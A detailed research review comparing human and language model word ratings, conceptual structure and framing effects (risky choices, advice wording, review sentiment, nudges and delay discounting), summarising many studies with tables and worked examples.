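In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and language model ratings of about 4,442 words, including abstract words such as "justice". The human ratings came from two existing collections with more than 4,000 participants. Seven of the 18 scales, including valence, excitement and concreteness, weren't tied to any particular sense or movement. Six were about senses such as smell and touch, and five were about actions with a part of the body, such as the hands or feet.

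Since people also disagree with each other, the researchers used the agreement between pairs of individuals as a benchmark. They counted the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with individuals less than other people did:

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
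| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that ratings of how strongly people experience a word through foot and leg actions correlated with human ratings at only 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For valence, the correlations exceeded 0.90 for both models.

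The gap for the senses varied more between models than the gap for movement. Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between words within each group of scales. For the two OpenAI models together, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower on the movement scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both the sensory and movement scales.

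Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. The scales most closely related to vision improved most between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. Between PaLM and Gemini, it accounted for 26%. But OpenAI changed much more than the use of images between its two models and published few details. Studdiford and colleagues found that image training had no benefit for the arrangement of objects, and a slight disadvantage after taking other factors into account, although their sample contained few models trained on images. Text fairly clearly leaves out some of what people know through their bodies, but it is less clear whether adding images fixes this.

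Newer models may close some of these gaps but not others. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 Mandarin speakers and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, to rate 766 nouns and verbs on ten dimensions, including perception, movement, space, time, emotion and animacy (how closely a word relates to living beings).

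Hong and colleagues compared pairs of dimensions rather than pairs of words, testing, for example, whether words that score high on space also tend to score high on movement. Space stood out most from the other dimensions in the human ratings, while animacy stood out most in the models' ratings. GPT-3.5's pattern was the least human-like of the five.

OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so the researchers ordered them by estimated size. Agreement with individual raters improved along this order on eight of the ten dimensions, all except animacy and emotion. The eight included perception and movement, so the gap between models and people on bodily dimensions may be shrinking.

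### Categories and figures of speech

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between compression, which means describing many things with few categories, and preserving meaning. According to the summary in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026), it found that models form broad categories much like people's but miss finer distinctions such as typicality. Most people, for example, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The study of 77 models also found a closer match between models and people for objects that people considered typical of their category than for unusual ones.

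This kind of error could weaken a framing effect. "Saved" and "not lost" differ much less than a lion and a banjo do, and a model that places both phrases in the same broad category might not respond to the difference.

Bollepally and colleagues wrote or collected 240 sentences that included idioms, jokes, sarcasm and Gen Z slang, along with altered versions that removed the effect, such as "the gas is food" for "this food is gas". Then 211 students and four models rated the sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The researchers calculated agreement on the average ratings for each type of sentence and on the distances between individual sentences.

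| Model | Average ratings, first prompt | Distances, first prompt | Average ratings, second prompt | Distances, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Apart from Llama with the first prompt, the models agreed with people more on average ratings than on distances. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. Their data support the weaker conclusion that a model can get the general character of sarcasm or slang right and still misjudge how particular sentences relate to each other. Averaging over many sentences cancels out errors on single ones, while distances between individual sentences retain them. We would therefore expect lower agreement on distances even if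 a system understood the sentences as people do but rated them a little erratically. Both measures also come from the models' ratings, and neither measures their internal representations directly.

### From answers to hidden states

*Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Giallanza and Campbell, 2024) was an early warning against treating these measures as interchangeable. People reason differently about the same item when the surrounding items or the task change. The leading models of the time also did this when they answered questions, but output embeddings from text-embedding models shifted less. A researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have underestimated how human-like the models' behaviour was.

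The embeddings' insensitivity to context may not extend to hidden states. The embeddings came from models built to return one list of numbers per text, whereas the hidden states of a model answering a question also depend on the question.

Du and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using 48 objects and two open models. They calculated one dissimilarity table from a model's triplet answers and another from the distances between its internal features for the same objects. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B the two tables correlated at 0.55, and for Qwen2-VL 7B, which also processes images, at 0.38. They then compared each table with the human one:

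| Model | Match between answers and people | Match between internal features and people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.42 |

So these models have human-like internal structure that is not just a product of how they phrase their answers. But the internal distances and the answers still differ greatly. One likely reason is that a plain distance counts every difference between two sets of features equally, while a question makes some differences more relevant than others. Qwen2-VL could have human-like knowledge that affects its answers but is barely visible in the overall distances.

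*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examines the representations that form while a model infers a concept, and reports that they converge on a structure that doesn't depend on the context. This structure predicts people's judgments and corresponds closely to patterns of activity in the human brain.

In earlier work, by contrast, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) concluded that conceptual structure "coheres in human cognition but not in large language models". But as the forum post *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* points out, they tested only tools and reptiles or amphibians, and models from 2023 are a poor guide to current ones.

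The studies differ in which kind of representation they measured:

| Study | Answers | Output embeddings | Hidden states or other internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Triplets | No | Yes, for a few open models |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Triplets | FastText only | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Word ratings | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Word ratings | No | No |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Sentence ratings | No | No |
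| Giallanza and Campbell | Reasoning tasks | Yes | No |
| *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* | No | No | Yes, during a concept-inference task |

The preference for answers is partly deliberate. Studdiford and colleagues argue that nobody has a general method for finding which parts of a model hold its semantic knowledge, so comparing hidden states across 77 models could be unfair to some of them. Giving people and models the same test avoids that problem. However, the result describes a model's answers to questions about similarity, which may differ from what influences its choice between two programs for fighting a disease.

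### Does the match include good and bad?

A model could show framing effects without matching every aspect of human semantics. Even if it captured little about how words relate to foot movements, it could still prefer "75% lean" to "25% fat" because "lean" has a more positive connotation. Valence, or how positive or negative a word is, is therefore the most important dimension to check. It is also among the dimensions on which models match people best when they rate single words directly.

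In the study by Xu and colleagues, valence ratings from GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings and at 0.83 with a second, independent set of human ratings. All four models in the study agreed with individual people about valence more than the people agreed with each other. The models may have seen some of the ratings during training, since such collections are public, but learning from ordinary text could also produce this pattern.

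In Hong and colleagues' study, valence was one of two dimensions on which larger models didn't agree with people significantly better than smaller ones did. They measured it with an emotion scale from −6 (very negative) to +6 (very positive). The result doesn't necessarily mean that agreement was poor. If GPT-3.5 already rates valence almost as people do, later models have little room to improve. The words also came from eight stories, and most were close to neutral. People's average ratings had a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of only 0.9, and agreement is hard to measure when ratings vary so little.

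Hong and colleagues found a different reason for doubt when they recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners. They tested how well ratings of the words accounted for the link between the storyteller's brain activity and the listeners'. All five models' emotion ratings explained part of this link that the human ratings on all ten dimensions did not, and models and people overlapped least on emotion.

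The researchers suggest that human emotional meaning depends on bodily and social experience that text doesn't supply. This is plausible, but a deficit would not usually add explanatory power. The models may instead have picked up something about the words that averaging 20 people's ratings didn't capture. Either way, the models' emotion ratings are not simply a copy of the human ones.

There is less evidence about how much valence contributes to the overall arrangement of concepts. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their analysis with 213 emotion words, for which the difference between good and bad should matter much more than it does for objects. Instruction tuning was again a strong predictor of how closely models matched people, with a coefficient of 0.235 compared with 0.135 for objects. If this reflects more than skill at the task, part of the human-like organisation of emotion comes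 from later training rather than the pretraining text.

Du and colleagues found a small example of a model representing valence as part of a topic. People had separate dimensions for animals and disgusting things, while Gemini had a single dimension for insects that corresponded to both. Bollepally and colleagues found relatively good matches for emotional sentences overall, but the match in distances for these sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across three models in Google's Gemma series.

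Valence ratings also have a limitation that a larger sample wouldn't remove. Researchers collect them by asking the model how good or bad an isolated word is, whereas a framing problem presents words in a sentence with numbers and people, without any question about valence. Finding out whether valence is active while the model reads a frame requires experiments on its hidden states.

Valence alone is not enough to explain the framing effect in the disease problem, even in theory. Fuzzy-trace theory and prospect theory also rely on other things, such as the human sense of "some" and "none", or of how much worse 600 deaths are than 400, and none of these studies tested whether models share them. The evidence that models have the semantic structure needed for framing effects is therefore considerably better for beef labels than for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble.

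## Do language models show the framing effects that people show?

When the wording of a problem changes, language models' answers usually shift in the same direction as people's, but often much further. It is less clear whether the same problems produce the effect in both, because researchers have rarely given people and models the same problems under both wordings.

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3 showed a framing effect on classic problems. Later studies cover newer models and several kinds of framing, allowing a more demanding comparison with people.

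### What counts as the same effect?

A model's framing effect can resemble the human one in three ways:

- Direction: the wording moves the model's answers the same way as it moves people's.
- Size: it moves them by a similar amount.
- Pattern: the effect is large for the same items, and shrinks or disappears under the same conditions.

A model can easily match the direction of a human framing effect on a single problem, because even one that reacted arbitrarily to wording would have an even chance of doing so.

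Size is harder to compare than it looks. A percentage for people counts different individuals who each answer once, while a percentage for a model counts repeated answers from one system. It also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer in proportion to the probability that the model gives it. At lower temperatures it favours the likelier answer more strongly, and at 0 it picks that answer practically every time. If there are only two possible answers, an answer with probability p has this probability at temperature T:

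p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose a model gives the sure option a probability of 60% under gain wording and 40% under loss wording at a temperature of 1. Its framing gap is 20 points, which would be ordinary for people. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities become 88.4% and 11.6%, and the gap grows to about 77 points. At 0, the gap is 100 points. Because the same model produces all three gaps, a large gap is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

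The best evidence that models and people share a mechanism would be framing effects that vary across items and conditions in the same way for both. This is because explanations of human framing mostly predict the same direction of effect but differ about how it changes with conditions, such as when part of the gamble's description is missing. Researchers can test for such a match only if they vary the items or conditions and have human results for the same variations.

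### Risky choices

The gaps of 27 to 79 points mentioned earlier come from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). They wrote four scenarios with 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third of the units, and the gamble saves either all of them or none. The gamble's chance of success is one in three in two scenarios and "between 10% and 50%" in the other two.

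The original versions word the outbreak and the fund as gains, and the storm and the wildfire as losses, so a difference between the two pairs could come from the topics instead of the wording. To rule this out, Chandramouli and Gernand added mirrored versions, which state the same facts in the opposite frame. Each model answered each version 30 times at a temperature of 1, each time in a new conversation with the options in random order. The six models made 11,519 choices in total, including those in the conditions with extra information described below.

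GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording, so its framing gap is 100 − 38 = 62 points. These are the results for all six models when they saw only the scenario:

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
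| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

(The researchers calculated the gaps before rounding, so Qwen3's differs by a point from the percentages shown.)

All six models show a framing effect in the same direction as people. The topics don't explain this, because every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash has a gap close to the 14 to 27 points typical of people. Temperature can't explain the larger gaps, since a setting of 1 leaves the models' probabilities unchanged.

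Wording also affected the gap. Each original scenario had two paraphrases with the same numbers, options and frame. Across the three versions, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The gap from a single wording is therefore a rough measure of a model's general sensitivity to gains and losses. Two of the paraphrases contain the word "exactly", but they don't test the "at least" reading, because in each set of paraphrases the word appears in only one scenario, either a gain or a loss.

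### Reading more before choosing

In other runs, the models could read up to two, three or four information cards before choosing. There were seven cards, with names such as "Cost", "Benefits", "Reliability" and "Worst case", and each had one line about each option. The gaps changed as follows:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
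| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Two cards reduced the gap in every model, but more cards didn't always reduce it further, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without any. Chandramouli and Gernand decided in advance to treat a gap as small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero, and just 2 of the 18 results with cards met this standard.

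Most of the cards count against the gamble, which takes effect later, has worse side effects or harms more people if it fails. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so the cards could have little effect except to make that choice more common under loss wording. This would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to the frame as before, so the smaller gap doesn't establish that models rely less on wording when they know more. The prompt also changed, because a model with cards first had to name the ones it wanted.

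The gap may also have shrunk because the cards showed the models both descriptions of the outcome. Seeing both removed the effect in Kühberger's early experiment with people, so a similar result in models would match that pattern. But for a loss-worded scenario, the card that states the outcome as people saved or money kept is "Benefits", and GPT-4.1 opened it in only 12% of its two-card runs. Its gap had already fallen from 62 points to 11 in those two-card runs, so seeing both descriptions probably explains little of the drop.

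Most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario with the wording "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in that scenario in 66 of 90 runs, and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both chose it at least 96% of the time. The models may have responded to the mention of death, or to the scenario's resemblance to a famous textbook problem.

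### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points before rounding. The difference was −4 points when they had opened two or three cards and 6 points when they had opened four.

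These numbers don't establish a match with the models' results, although they look similar. The students never saw the mirrored versions, and they all answered in the same order, with the two gain-worded scenarios first. A student might have chosen the gamble in the wildfire scenario because of the wording, because forest matters less than human lives, or because it was the last question. Students also decided how many cards to read. They opened at most one card in 28% of the gain-worded decisions and in 54% of the later, loss-worded ones, which suggests that some were getting tired. Those who read more may have been more careful people in general.

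We can avoid the last problem by ignoring the number of cards. Over all 792 decisions, the students chose the safe option 67% of the time in the gain scenarios and 56% of the time in the loss scenarios, a difference of 11 points. Topic and order still affect this figure, so it is at best a rough sign of the usual human direction. Chandramouli and Gernand themselves decline to compare its size with the models'. (A separate study by Ge and colleagues does include a matched human experiment on risky choices, but its main subject is the contrast between conversational and reasoning models.)

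### Advice about a risky step

People who ask a chatbot for advice are more likely to ask whether they should do something that might not work out than to offer it a choice between a sure option and a gamble. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether framing affects the answers to such questions, using 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt mentions either a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome or a 40% chance that it won't.

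Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to scenarios like this, with chances of success of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The answer differed between the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 of these. In the rest, the model answered "yes" or "no" under one wording and "uncertain" under the other.

Most changes were toward a more cautious answer under loss wording. The answer went from uncertain under gain wording to no under loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from yes to uncertain in 681. Together these make up 92% of all changes. In the disease problem, loss wording instead makes both models and people more willing to gamble. The two results are compatible because the startup question is closer to attribute framing. Only the description of the plan's chance of success changes, and in attribute framing negative wording also makes people's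 judgments less favourable.

The temperature was 0, where a slight shift toward one option can flip an answer. Zhang and colleagues checked whether random variation could explain the changes by asking three of the models the same questions several times, in more conversational wording. Two answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings. Three people who didn't know which wording a model had been given also judged that the answers to loss-worded questions presented the plan as riskier, with an average rating of 3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale.

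The researchers tried two ways to make the advice more consistent. In one, they stated both probabilities in the prompt, and the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the gain and loss versions of a question are then identical. The remaining 6.7% should just be random variation, and it is close to the 7.1% for repeated questions.

The other attempt is more informative about the models. Zhang and colleagues kept the original wording but told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms. The answer still changed in 22.8% of cases. Human participants behaved similarly after Chick, Reyna and Corbin taught them about the missing information.

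The models' advice matches the direction of human attribute framing, but the study can't show a match in size or pattern, because nobody asked people what they would do in the 240 scenarios. For example, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 points when it was 80%. We don't know whether the effect on people would shrink in the same way.

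The models also may not have made a mistake. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may have doubts about the plan, and a good adviser might take that into account. This is the information leakage explanation from the research on people, and it applies more naturally to a personal request for advice than to the disease problem.

### Mixed reviews

The best evidence on whether models' framing effects follow the same pattern as people's comes from a task that uses "framing" in a broader sense than usual. For *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) built a dataset called WildFrame from 1,000 clearly positive or negative sentences in Amazon reviews. They used GPT-4 to add a clause with the opposite tone to each sentence, as in "I love it! But it's too expensive." Five people and eleven models then judged whether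 the result was positive or negative overall.

For each sentence, the researchers counted how many people sided with the added clause. They then calculated how strongly each model's answers correlated with these counts across sentences. The correlation was lowest for GPT-3.5 (0.52) and GPT-4o (0.57). The more recent GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, similar to some much smaller open models.

The correlation of 0.52 is a moderate match. The model's answers account for about 27% of the variation in people's judgments, though no model could account for all of it, because five people give only a noisy estimate of how people in general would judge a sentence. People also sided with the added clause more often when it was positive than when it was negative, as did every model except GPT-4o.

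The disagreements followed a pattern. All five people judged "I love it! But it's too expensive" as positive, while GPT-5-mini gave more weight to the complaint. Another sentence began with childhood abuse and went on to mention resilience and growth. People tended to judge it by its hopeful ending, and GPT-5-mini judged it by its negative beginning. Models may therefore rate the valence of single words almost as people do but combine the good and bad parts of a sentence differently.

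However, the added clause gives new information. A product that is too expensive is worse than one that isn't, so a reader who changes their judgment isn't responding to wording alone, and the change isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. The study shows that people and models weigh mixed evidence in partly similar ways, which is relevant to attribute framing but doesn't demonstrate it.

### Subject matter and other kinds of wording

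If models learn framing effects from human text, the effects may vary with the subject, because people write differently about sport, careers and war. Payne (2025) tested this in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* by having models choose between a sure option, a moderate gamble and a bold one, all with the same average result. He used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

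The results varied widely between scenarios. As the coach of a team in a championship game, the models chose the boldest option 86% of the time in the loss version and 1% of the time in the gain version. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where they chose the safe option 87% of the time in the loss version and 42% in the gain version. The framing made hardly any difference in a business merger. In a border dispute, the models chose to match the other side's troop deployment 75% of the time in the loss version and 32% in the gain version, and otherwise chose to negotiate.

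Payne concludes that models have absorbed human habits of judgment that depend on context, but the gain and loss versions of his scenarios describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship scenario, the score is tied with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a small lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only keeps the deficit from growing by half a point. A good coach would also play safe in the first case and take risks in the second. In the career scenario, the person's industry is collapsing only in the loss version, and that collapse is a good reason to take a guaranteed job.

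Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely mathematical version, and the effect disappeared. The models almost always rated the options equally good, and when they had to choose, they always took the sure option. This fits his view that the effect comes from language, but a simpler explanation is that o3, in the reasoning Payne quotes, treats the value of an outcome as equal to its size. That assumption makes the three options equal and rules out prospect theory's curved value function, whatever the frame. The mathematical version also removes the difference between a tied game and a nearly hopeless one.

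The study therefore provides little evidence about analogy by any of the three standards, because the direction of the effect depends on the scenario and there are no human answers to compare its size or pattern with. It does show that results from one topic may not carry over to another, which also limits what we can conclude from four scenarios about 600 endangered units.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) changed the facts less between wordings. In its puzzle, everyone in the world chooses A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too. One version includes the words "If you choose option A, you will survive", while the other states that everyone will survive if most people choose B. Claude models chose B in 3 of 40 trials with the first wording and in 39 of 40 with the second. For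 Grok models, the numbers were 14 and 21 of 40.

The evidence is weak, however. The study ran only five trials per model for each wording, and some totals don't match its description. The 14 DeepSeek models should have given 70 answers per wording, but the results include only 30. The version about everyone surviving also never states that choosing A is safe, so readers have to infer it. The study had no human participants, so it shows only that the wording can have a very large effect on models.

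An earlier study, *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024), covered a wider range of language. It adapted materials from human experiments on word choice, metaphor and grammar, and found only some of the human effects in models. The missing effects are evidence that models don't fully match people, although the models tested are now old.

### Nudges with a human baseline

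The clearest comparison of effect sizes in models and people comes from research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any options. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a game from an earlier experiment with people. Each player sees several baskets containing hidden numbers of prizes and tries to pick the most valuable one. Revealing a number costs points, so the best strategy is to reveal a few and then choose.

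*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) compares how people and models respond to nudges in a game. When the game offered one basket as the default, people accepted it 88% of the time, and several models did so 99% to 100% of the time. When the game made unhelpful information cheaper to reveal, people used it 57% of the time and most models 83% to 100%. When a suggestion came after the player had already chosen, however, some models followed it less often than people did, 7% to 13% of the time compared with 25%.

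Part of this excess may come from the temperature. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), used a temperature of 0.2. By the formula above, a model that gave the default the human probability of 88% would accept it more than 99.9% of the time at that temperature. If the published study used the same setting, some models could be closer to people than their answers suggest.

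The temperature doesn't so easily explain how the models looked for information. In the earlier version, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose a basket without revealing anything, while GPT-4o mini often paid to reveal many numbers, apparently whole rows or columns at a time. Such differences don't always show in the score. When offered a default, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned an estimated 179.54 points, slightly more than people's 174.92. We would expect identical scores if these models always took the default, which happened to be a good basket.

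A similar difference in effect size appeared in a more realistic setting, online shopping. A project page from the MIT Media Lab describes more than 80,000 experiments in which 17 models shopped online. The order of the products, their prices and ratings, and various nudges all strongly affected the models' choices but affected people's much less.

These are not framing effects in the narrow sense, because a default or a suggestion doesn't change how the options are described. It may also give useful information about which option is good. But the results make it less surprising that framing gaps are often larger in models than in people. If models respond strongly to many kinds of cue, a large framing gap doesn't necessarily come from how they represent gains and losses.

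### How the studies compare

| Study | Newest models tested | Direction | Size | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandramouli and Gernand | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | Matches | Mostly larger than in people | No fair human comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Matches human attribute framing | No human choices | No human choices |
| Lior and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Matches, but the facts change too | Doesn't isolate the effect of wording | Moderate match across sentences |
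| Payne | o3, Claude Sonnet 4 | Depends on the topic | No human choices | No human choices |
| Cherep and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 models | Mostly matches, for nudges | Often larger, sometimes smaller | Different search for information |

The studies that change only the wording don't have people answer the same items under each version, and the studies with suitable human data test something broader than wording.

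The evidence is also dated, because the developers of the most recent models tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) have since released stronger ones. Chandramouli and Gernand used one of the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, to write their paraphrases but didn't test how it responds to framing.

Newer and more capable models aren't always less sensitive to wording, so it is risky to guess how they will behave from results on older models. In the study of advice, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63% of cases, much more often than any other model. But GPT-5 did so in 33% of cases, slightly more often than the older, smaller GPT-4.1-mini, at 29%.

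## Can closeness in meaning alone tilt a choice?

Studies of framed choices mostly record what a model picks without establishing why. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* proposes that some descriptions of a reward lie close in meaning to words about the future, and that this closeness biases the model's choice between taking a reward now and waiting. Experiments on hidden states support part of this, because pushing a model toward the long term changes its choices about money. There is much less evidence that a large sum of money pushes the model in that direction.

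### Four effects in choices about time

The preprint deals with intertemporal choices, in which someone picks either a smaller reward soon or a larger one later. People usually discount delayed rewards, meaning that a reward is worth less to them the longer they have to wait for it. How steeply they discount depends on the offer and its presentation:

- Magnitude effect: people are more patient when the sums are larger. Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori (2022), in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, give the example of someone who would take £15 now over £30 in three months, but would wait three months for £3,000 instead of taking £1,500 now. Waiting doubles the money in both cases.
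- Sign effect: people discount losses less than gains. Someone might want an extra £20 to wait three months for £100, but agree to pay only £5 extra to put off a £100 bill for as long (these numbers are invented).
- Hidden-zero effect: people choosing between $5 today and $50 in two weeks become more patient if the first option reads "$5 today and $0 in two weeks".
- Decimal effect: people are more patient when the amounts look like $11.72 than when they look like $11.00.

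The preprint reports that language models show the first three effects but not the decimal effect. Of those three, only the hidden-zero effect is a framing effect in the strict sense, because "$0 in two weeks" just states what the reader could already work out. The other two effects involve changes to the offer itself, such as from £15 to £1,500 or from being owed money to owing it.

The preprint also reports that models discount exponentially, whereas people discount hyperbolically. If A is the amount, t the delay in days and k the discount rate, the value V under each rule is:

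- Exponential: V = A × e^(−kt)
- Hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kt)

Suppose k is 0.01, and someone can have $100 now or $120 in 30 days. Then add 360 days to both dates:

| Rule | $100 now | $120 in 30 days | $100 in 360 days | $120 in 390 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 88.90 | 2.73 | 2.43 |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 92.31 | 21.74 | 24.49 |

Both discounters prefer $100 now to $120 in 30 days. When both payments are delayed by another 360 days, the hyperbolic discounter switches to the $120, while the exponential discounter still prefers the $100. An exponential discounter never switches when the same delay is added to both options, because the delay multiplies both values by the same number. *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (2010) notes that the hyperbolic curve better fits the results of experiments with people.

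### Are models repeating what they have read?

According to the preprint, the two mismatches suggest that models aren't simply repeating published findings. A model that imitated the research on people should discount hyperbolically and show the decimal effect too.

The missing decimal effect is weak evidence for this, because the effect is obscure. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes three experiments on it, all by the same team. A model could easily have learned the better-known effects without learning this one. Hyperbolic discounting, however, is one of the most famous findings in the field, and if a model had learned the hidden-zero effect from the literature, its training data would almost certainly have covered hyperbolic discounting too.

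Exponential discounting could also come from text, since finance textbooks use it to calculate the present value of future payments. But a model that only applied the textbook formula would show no magnitude effect, because a fixed rate makes no distinction between doubling £15 and doubling £1,500. For recall to explain both results, the model would have to draw the curve from finance and the biases from psychology, which is possible but somewhat contrived.

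The bigger problem is that other studies disagree about the curve. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts some months later. A hyperbola closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and the hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger. If a model discounts hyperbolically, the stronger of the two arguments against recall no longer applies to it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models. *Artificial Finance* (2025) fitted a standard formula to the answers of several models, including GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, and the fit implied that money gains value with delay, which makes no economic sense.

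Studies disagree even about how patient language models are overall. The models in *LLM economicus?* (2024) all discounted the future more steeply than people do, but *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates three to eight times lower than people's.

### A toy version of the account

The preprint reports that large sums lie close to words about the future in models' embeddings. This is plausible because people often mention such sums when writing about mortgages, pensions and long-term budgets.

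This example uses invented numbers to show how closeness in meaning could change a choice. Each option's score is its value plus four times its cosine similarity to the word "later". If the delayed option's score exceeds the immediate one's by d, the model waits with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Waiting always doubles the money, so suppose the immediate option always leads by 1 point on value alone.

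| Choice | Cosine of immediate option with "later" | Cosine of delayed option with "later" | d | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 now or $30 in three months | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1 + 4 × 0.20 = −0.2 | 45% |
| $1,500 now or $3,000 in three months | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1 + 4 × 0.40 = 0.6 | 65% |
| The same, if "$1,500 now" is also closer to "later" | 0.30 | 0.50 | −1 + 4 × 0.20 = −0.2 | 45% |

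The second row shows a magnitude effect of about 20 points. But $1,500 is also a large sum, and if it too lies closer to "later", as in the third row, both options gain equally and the effect disappears. The same difficulty arises with pleasant words in the disease problem.

The hidden zero is even harder to explain with this rule. Changing "$5 today" to "$5 today and $0 in two weeks" adds a mention of the future, which should raise the score of the immediate option and make the model less patient, but the real effect is more patience.

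The account works better if closeness is measured over the whole question, so that large sums or future dates anywhere in it favour the delayed option. It then predicts the right direction for both effects. But it also predicts that adding "$0 today" to the delayed option will make a model less patient, because the addition brings in a word about the present. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) reports that this addition has no effect in people, and explains the hidden-zero effect by how people spread their attention over time. Giving a model each zero separately would be an easy test of whether it relies on association.

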